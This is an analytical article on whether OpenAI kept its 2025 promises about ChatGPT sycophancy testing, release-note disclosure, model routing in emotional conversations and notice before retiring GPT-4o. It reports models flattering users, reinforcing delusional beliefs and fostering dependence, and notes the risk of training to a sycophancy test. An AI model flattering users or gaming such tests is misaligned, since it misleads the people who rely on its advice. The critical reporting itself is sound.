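OpenAI has accepted in principle that approval in the moment is not enough. After withdrawing HH, it promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, which could reach people who never post or click. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It did not explain in either post how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how much weight that measure would have in training.

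Such a measure is hard to build. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but someone still using ChatGPT after three months may have received hundreds of answers, and OpenAI can't tell from their return which ones helped. OpenAI could instead give two versions of a model to separate groups for three months and compare them. But it changed GPT-5.3 Instant after 13 days, so many versions would be gone before the results came in. A slow test would make more sense for a lasting question, such as how much praise to give, because the results could guide later models too.

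A simpler method would be to show users one of ChatGPT's replies a week or a month later and ask whether it had been good advice. By then they would know how a conversation with their boss had gone, or whether a business plan had attracted any customers. Their ratings could also serve as a reward signal, since each would concern a single reply. But the people ChatGPT had served worst might have stopped using it and would be the least likely to respond.

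## Has OpenAI kept its promises about changing ChatGPT?

Users can't see how much weight OpenAI gives to their approval, so they depend on what the company chooses to test and disclose. Most of its promises about testing and disclosure date from 2 May 2025, when it explained how the flattering update had passed its checks. OpenAI said that faults in a model's behaviour, including its personality, could stop a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test models for sycophancy before releasing them and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In August 2025, after OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o and then restored it, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew the model.

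| Promise | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let personality faults stop a release | Unknown | OpenAI's release notes describe no such case |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Partly kept | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5, but none with its style updates of 2026 |
| Let volunteers try some versions early | Unknown | The closest examples were not trials of a new personality |
| Announce even subtle changes | Partly kept | OpenAI announced many, but explained a cut in thinking time 25 days late |
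| Explain known limitations | Partly kept | Some appear in safety reports, but not in the notes on personality updates |
| Give plenty of notice before withdrawing GPT-4o | Broken | Users got 15 days |

Two verdicts are "unknown" because OpenAI makes these decisions in private. Outsiders learn of a blocked release only if the company tells them, so OpenAI may have blocked one even though no case is known.

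### Has a fault stopped a release?

The nearest thing to a blocked release came a month after the promise, but users had already received the update. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Its automated monitoring had detected more "content flags", a term the company didn't explain. OpenAI announced the withdrawal in its model release notes, where it had never announced the update.

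In August 2026, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), disclosed that the new model did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, by more than chance would explain. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that undesirable answers had not become more common in live trials.

OpenAI again trusted a live trial over a warning sign, as it did in its April 2025 mistake, but this time it measured how often the answers were bad rather than whether users liked the model. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so the test exaggerates how often real conversations go wrong.

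Still, a live trial can easily miss an increase in something so rare. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a trial with 100,000 users would include only about 150 people a week who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI didn't give the size of its trial, but it promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the two results differed.

OpenAI has added sycophancy to its tests, as the GPT-5 system card showed, but it has been less consistent about publishing the results. The August 2026 report covers emotional reliance, mental health and factual errors, but none of those sections includes a sycophancy score. Results can also arrive late. Users had been talking with the GPT-5 update of 3 October 2025 for more than three weeks when OpenAI published its results on 27 October in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

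Some outside evidence suggests that the models themselves have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also cites Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. For sycophancy, however, the article relies on OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 had reduced it by more than two-thirds, a figure that was over a year old by then.

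The promise about volunteers was the most cautious of the six, since OpenAI said only that it planned such trials "in some cases". MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) reports that, at launch, companies and universities could turn on GPT-5.1 and try it for seven days before it became their default. But ordinary subscribers were already receiving the model, so this was a gentler rollout and not a test before launch.

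The November 2026 trial of the merged Chat and Work comes closer to what OpenAI promised, and it drew complaints about ChatGPT's personality. If OpenAI extends the merged version in December without addressing those complaints, the early trial will have made little difference.

### How specific are the release notes?

OpenAI's release notes have become much more specific since August 2024, when the company described an update to GPT-4o as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and couldn't say how the model's answers differed. In 2026 it named some of the teaser phrases it wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to use less. It also disclosed how it wanted GPT-5.2 Instant's tone to change and that it had used the system prompt to change it.

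OpenAI also announces changes that it considers minor. It published a note about the more measured tone of its 10 February update, which Altman called "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. For the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI promised more focused answers, less unnecessary formatting, and useful corrections where mere agreement wouldn't help, as described in the Japanese version of its announcement, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026).

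None of OpenAI's five notes on changes to ChatGPT's style between January and May 2026 mentions known limitations. OpenAI has disclosed such limitations before. In June 2025, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might slightly reduce audio quality and that the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling adverts or background music. Readers can tell from the style notes which fault OpenAI meant to fix, but not whether it succeeded or what got worse.

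ChatGPT's behavior did get worse in October, when GPT-6 reached people on the Free and Go plans and those who hadn't signed in. Three weeks later, on the 29th, OpenAI updated the model for these users to make it more concise and reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes OpenAI's announcements. Either OpenAI's tests had missed the flattery, or the company had seen it and thought it acceptable.

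The note to users doesn't mention that the less flattering version makes more factual errors. OpenAI disclosed this in a separate safety report, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). The new version did worse than the previous one on all six of the company's measures of factual accuracy, though still better than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder version of the test from 27.2 to 22.8. Answers were about 12% shorter, but OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, so shorter answers alone probably don't explain the drop.

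In this case, OpenAI explained the known limitations, but not where most users would look. It showed the error rates only in a chart, without giving the numbers. For flattery, it published no sample conversations or comparison with the earlier version, as the technology site Mixed pointed out. OpenAI's main ChatGPT release notes for the end of October listed an increase in usage limits on the 29th but not this update.

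The update also shows how much discretion OpenAI's promise about blocking releases leaves the company. In May 2025, OpenAI listed hallucination (stating false information as fact) among the faults that could stop a launch, but a moderate increase in factual errors evidently wasn't enough to stop this update.

### The missing thinking time

OpenAI's clearest failure to announce a change was its cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time on 10 January 2026. It explained the cut only in a note on 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting, which it had shortened by mistake. In the same note, OpenAI disclosed another small cut, made the day before, to the Standard setting.

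For 25 days, people who had chosen the Extended setting got less thinking time than they had asked for, and OpenAI didn't tell them in its release notes. Some may have concluded, as users did in 2023, that the model had become lazy, and this time they would have been right. OpenAI still hasn't given figures for the reduction.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce updates to its models, and in the same post it wrote that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The promise arguably didn't cover this change, which was only to a setting, but for someone using GPT-5.2 Thinking to check a contract, the amount of thinking may matter more than a new tone.

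OpenAI said it made the January cut in thinking time because people preferred faster responses. Like other approval signals, this preference can mislead, because people notice a delay immediately but may never notice an error that more thinking would have prevented. OpenAI also said it would keep adjusting thinking time based on experiments. It didn't promise to announce each change, so another unannounced cut is quite possible.

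### Who answers an emotional message?

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that its router could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". GPT-4o had been back in the menu for only three weeks. Many people had chosen it for emotional conversations, which the router was most likely to send to a different model.

Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models and protested. On 27 September Turley confirmed on X that ChatGPT might "switch mid-chat" to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Wu documents both statements. In Wu's collection of #keep4o posts, 5,746 posts, about 21% of those that made a demand, asked OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to how the model behaved. That category also includes complaints about system prompts and safety rules, so the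 count doesn't measure how many people objected to the switching itself.

On 3 October, OpenAI said it would send conversations involving acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model. It said GPT-5 Instant now handled them just as well and would provide help more quickly. Users who had selected GPT-4o to avoid its successor would therefore be moved to that successor at their most emotional moments.

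OpenAI had a good reason to switch models, since the clinicians it consulted that autumn judged the updated GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o in such conversations. The accusation of secrecy is only partly fair. OpenAI announced the routing before the protests began, but didn't mention it in the model release notes until 3 October, a month after the announcement.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", which helps only those who already suspect a switch. A label on each rerouted answer would have informed exactly the people affected without making the answer less safe. The best argument against a label is that people who learned what triggered the switch might hide their distress to avoid it. That is a real risk, but users discovered the switching anyway, and finding out for themselves probably damaged their trust more than a label would have.

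### Fifteen days' notice for GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had restored the model in August 2025 because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to other models. The company said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered a better personality, more support for creative work and more ways to customise the style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

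The announcement doesn't mention sycophancy or the lawsuits over GPT-4o. Some staff did have such concerns. According to Wu, Roon, an OpenAI employee, had written on X in November that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post. One employee's opinion doesn't show why the company acted, but if safety did influence the decision, OpenAI withheld a reason that some users might have respected more than a usage figure.

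Fifteen days looks short beside the notice OpenAI has given for other withdrawals from ChatGPT:

| What OpenAI withdrew | Announced | Last day or planned date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
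| Advanced and Standard Voice | 10 November 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (in Chat) | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | 30 days |

OpenAI retired GPT-5 on the same day as GPT-4o, and GPT-5's users had known for three months. The date for the voice modes comes from *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes. OpenAI hasn't always given dated notice. Its note of 14 October 2026 announced that it was retiring GPT-5.5 but gave no end date.

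Individual subscribers lost GPT-4o in February, but business and education customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that they had set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. These customers had 64 days from the announcement, more than four times as long as individual subscribers. OpenAI evidently accepted that organisations need time to rebuild what depends on a model, but a self-employed writer on the Plus plan needs that time too.

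Altman had promised "plenty" of notice before GPT-4o was withdrawn. OpenAI has never defined "plenty", but 15 days is the shortest notice in the table, and GPT-4o is the one model whose users had been promised more. In OpenAI's defence, Altman had said in August that the company would watch GPT-4o's usage before deciding how long to keep it. Subscribers therefore couldn't assume it would stay and in effect had six months to find an alternative, but they had no date to plan around.

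Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which draws on reporting by Wired, describes a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. In China, where users need a VPN to reach ChatGPT, some threatened to cancel their subscriptions and others reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) reports that many people grieved on Reddit.

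Users who followed OpenAI's advice and moved to the newer models soon had to move again. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March and GPT-5.2 on 12 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes update (2026-06-12)* (2026). OpenAI had given GPT-5.2's improvements as one reason for retiring GPT-4o, but it removed GPT-5.2 only four months after GPT-4o.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but not the version that subscribers had just lost. According to Wu, OpenAI never released its planned dated version of the March 2025 model, and the newest dated GPT-4o is still the one from November 2024. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API model that had followed ChatGPT's version. After business customers lost access in April, it seems nobody outside OpenAI could use or test the GPT-4o that people had argued about in 2025.

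### What outsiders have asked for

Even among GPT-4o's defenders, only a minority asked for longer notice or access to old versions. In Wu's collection, about 12% of the posts that made a demand asked for a fairer transition, such as reasonable notice or an adequate replacement. Under 4% asked OpenAI to preserve old versions or let people run them independently, and about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. But Wu stopped collecting posts in March 2026, and the demand for preservation has since become more prominent as the remaining versions disappear.

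On 7 October 2026, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. BlueBeba compares this to wanting the finished dish without the recipe, and complains that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to release. The oldest version of GPT-4o in the API was due to close on 23 October. The other versions will close on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a warning to website owners whose software may depend on them.

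OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, two days before it first removed GPT-4o, so it doesn't object to publishing weights in principle. GPT-4o is a much harder case because once people have the weights, the company can't withdraw the model, correct it, or send a suicidal user's messages to a safer one. Given what GPT-4o told some vulnerable people, publishing it without restrictions would be difficult to defend.

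Giving only approved researchers access would avoid most of that danger. They could measure how sycophantic the March and April 2025 versions were, which OpenAI has never disclosed, and compare them with today's default models. This wouldn't satisfy people who miss GPT-4o as a companion, but it would let outsiders check the company's account.

Publishing sycophancy results would take even less work. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked how the flattering update had scored on internal tests. OpenAI could run the same test on the old and new versions of each default model and put both scores in the release note. Publishing the scores would give OpenAI a reason to train its models for the test, so the test would need new questions from time to time, preferably written by someone outside the company.

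The state attorneys general who have sued OpenAI may obtain some of this information without its agreement. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accuses the company of concealing the features that make ChatGPT sycophantic, Tom's Guide reported in *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* The allegation is unproven, but if the case reaches the stage where both sides must exchange evidence, Arizona could demand test results and internal messages that OpenAI has not made public.
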